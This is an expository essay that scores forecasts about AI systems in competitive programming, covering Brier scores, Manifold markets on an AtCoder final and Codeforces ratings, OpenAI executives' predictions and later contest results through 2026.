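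The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters do best on this score, on average, if they report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 25%, and says so, expects to score 0.5625 a quarter of the time and 0.0625 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.1875. If they said 10% instead, their expected score would worsen to 0.21, and if they said 0%, it would worsen to 0.25.

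### The AtCoder market

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that users write. On 12 July 2025, the page for its market *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* listed a related market, "Would AI beat humans at AtCoder Grand Finals (16 July 2025)", with a price of 25%. The related market's rules, number of traders, price during the match and resolution are not available.

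Somebody was therefore already asking about the match at least three days before atcoder_official announced it on Codeforces.

Since Psyho won, the market's 25% forecast for the AI scores 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If OpenAI's system had held its lead, the market's forecast would have scored 0.5625. A 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001, much better than the market's, but it was probably far too low, because the system led for most of the contest.

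One match can't show whether Manifold's traders were well calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time, and it takes many forecasts to check that. A human win was 75% likely if the AI's true chance of winning was 25%, and 50% likely if its true chance was 50%, so Psyho's victory favours the lower estimate by only 1.5 to 1. Even 20 forecasts would be a weak test, because if each event had a 25% chance, anywhere from two to eight of them could easily happen.

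Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 485 forecasters answering *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* put the chance at 0.8%, and no AI won. That forecast scores 0.000064, almost a thousand times better than the AtCoder one, but the question was much easier.

### The wording of the question

The market's title uses the name "Grand Finals", which AtCoder doesn't use, and doesn't specify a division. The date suggests the Heuristic final, because AtCoder held the Algorithm final on 17 July. The division probably didn't affect the answer, because OpenAI's system competed only in the Heuristic final.

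The words "beat humans" matter more. They most naturally mean finishing ahead of every human, and the AI finished behind one. If the rules had required it to beat only most of the humans, the answer would have been yes and a 25% forecast would have scored 0.5625.

A yes/no question about first place also gives no credit for second. Two forecasters might both give the AI a 25% chance of winning. One expects it to be near the top even if it loses, and gives it a 75% chance of a top-three finish. The other expects it to win or do badly, and gives it only a 26% chance of a top-three finish. They would get the same score on Manifold's question, although the first had a much better idea of how strong the system was. On a question about the top three, the first would have scored 0.06 and the second 0.55.

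### The evidence before the match

The most relevant public result was ALE-Agent's 21st place among more than 1,000 people in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest on 18 May 2025, according to Sakana AI. The agent climbed from 82nd place after giving its simulated annealing program a wider variety of changes to try. It had finished 154th in the previous contest in the series.

Finishing 21st is far from winning a final against people who usually place higher. The final was also longer, which was a disadvantage for AI systems at the time. Imajuku and colleagues measured AI systems' results on AtCoder's performance scale, which usually runs from 0 to 3,500. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044 on 40 past problems when it could not keep improving a working program, compared with a human average of 1,260. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, had four hours to improve its programs and averaged 1,677 on problems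 from short contests and 1,307 on problems from long ones. On a selection of ten problems, ALE-Agent scored 2,285 on those from short contests and 1,474 on those from long ones.

These figures were far below the level of a finalist. The twelve people profiled in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* for 2026 had ratings between 2,904 and 3,332. A rating gives extra weight to a person's best results, so it isn't the same as an average. But even when converted to a rating, ALE-Agent's results on the ten problems came to 2,222.

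There were also reasons to expect more from OpenAI. Its executives had said it had stronger models than the ones it had released. It had also chosen to enter a public match, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected an embarrassing result. Public tests of o3 and o4-mini were little help in predicting the performance of a model that nobody outside the company had tried.

A forecast of 25% is reasonable given these facts. A typical finalist in a field of 13 would have about an 8% chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI had a system far better than the public models, with a 90% chance of winning, and an 80% chance that its system was only as good as a typical finalist. The AI's overall chance of winning would then be about 24%. Manifold's traders may have reasoned differently, but they could have arrived at their price without thinking the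 AI was the favourite.

Small markets can also miss public information. In Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal*, which had 27 traders, one user pointed out that o3 had reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2024 informatics olympiad. The result was a month old, and the user was disappointed that apparently nobody on Manifold had noticed it.

### Forecasts by Altman, Weil and Iwata

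At the University of Tokyo in February 2025, Sam Altman said of OpenAI's ranking in competitive programming that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year", according to the post *We're doing this new project called Stargate*. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model ranked about one millionth among competitive programmers, that a later model reached the top 10,000, and that o3 was 175th. He thought an internal model was already at around 50th.

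These rankings understate the remaining distance. According to Manifold, o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2,727 and the best human had 3,985. Codeforces ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. The standard formula gives the weaker competitor a 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of finishing ahead, where d is the difference in ratings. With a difference of 1,258 points, the competitor ranked 175th would finish ahead of the best human about once in 1,400 contests.

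Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was more confident. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025), he said he thought 2025 would be the year that AI became "better than humans at competitive coding forever". He qualified this with "at least by competitive coding benchmarks", but the headline said AI would soon surpass human coders. He compared the change to computers overtaking people at multiplication and chess, and said there was "no going back".

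Neither executive gave a probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score for their forecasts. Altman's "maybe" could mean 20% or 60%. Unlike outsiders, both men knew about unreleased models, but they also had a commercial interest in making OpenAI's progress sound fast. One commenter on the post about Altman's talk wrote that he says what is advantageous and that it is only sometimes true.

Yoichi Iwata of AtCoder correctly expected a human to win the 2025 final, but he was surprised that OpenAI's system came second. Iwata had co-written the ALE-Bench study, which concluded that leading AI systems could generally match novice to intermediate competitors. He underestimated OpenAI's system, perhaps because he was judging it by the models he had been able to test.

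Manifold's traders had the AI as a three-to-one underdog, and Iwata expected it to lose. Understanding AI described its second place as surprisingly strong for the time. Tom's Hardware wrote after the match that the AI "was widely expected to dominate", but the article cites no forecasts, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. The claim may be partly based on predictions like Weil's, but he was talking about the whole of 2025 and did not mention AtCoder.

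### The Codeforces market

The question in Manifold's Codeforces market was much closer to what Altman and Weil had predicted. The market would resolve Yes if an AI company announced and verified a rating above 3,985 by 31 December 2025. The table shows how each price would score under either outcome.

| Date in 2025 | Price | Traders | Brier score if No | Brier score if Yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
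| 9 January | 69% | 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 31 January | 42% | 6 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 5 April | 68% | not available | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 12 July | 25% | 25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The January prices barely count as a market forecast. On 9 January, the three traders had apparently bet a total of 72 units of Manifold's play money, and the site gives each new user 1,000. By the end of the month, the market had six traders and the price was 42%.

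The April price is better supported. On the same day, 28 traders in Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* gave a 69% chance that an AI would reach a rating of 4,000 or more by the end of the year, and only a 9% chance that the top rating would be between 3,750 and 4,000. Many people outside OpenAI evidently shared Weil's optimism about three weeks after his interview.

By 12 July, the probability had fallen to 25%. More than half the year had passed, and a company still had to announce and verify such a rating. Traders had also become more doubtful that an AI would take first place at the International Mathematical Olympiad, lowering the probability from 39% at the end of January to 10% in July. Manifold's traders were therefore generally sceptical that AI would beat the very best humans that year when they put the AtCoder final at 25%.

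It is unclear how Manifold resolved the Codeforces market, but it probably resolved No. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reported after the collegiate programming finals in September 2025 that a few dozen people were still ahead of AI on Codeforces. If the market resolved No, traders' forecasts were much better in July than in April. But the July traders had three more months of information, so they weren't necessarily better forecasters.

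### The olympiad and the collegiate finals

Two major contests in the following months tested the company forecasts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system placed sixth at the 2025 informatics olympiad when ranked with the 330 human contestants. That put it in the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier, when OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal.

OpenAI's perfect score at the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals in September came from several general-purpose reasoning models working together. According to a post by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, which Willison quotes, their first answer was correct on 11 problems. They needed nine submissions to solve the hardest problem, which no human team solved.

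The collegiate result supports Weil's forecast better than Altman's. Weil had said "by competitive coding benchmarks", and a perfect score at one of the world's most important contests is a strong result by that standard. Altman was talking about ranking first among individuals, which a single team contest doesn't establish. The olympiad result is weaker evidence against both forecasts than it seems, because they had until the end of December to come true.

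However, Weil also said "forever", which implies that people would stop winning by the end of 2025. A human still beat the best AI entry in Meta's Hacker Cup that December, though that entry did not come from a leading AI company. OpenAI's victories in both AtCoder divisions in July 2026 fit Weil's description much better. He seems to have been right about the direction but six or seven months too early.

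### Expectations for the 2026 finals

By 2026, some of the best human competitors expected to lose. In AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists*, ksun48, who had qualified in second place, gave his aspiration as "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models). ecnerwala wanted to "Win it all!" These are aims, and partly jokes, so they can't be scored as forecasts. tour1st, who became the best human in the final, had hoped to "Reach Top 11".

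Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said during the Algorithm final that he had expected the company's system to solve every problem, which it later did.
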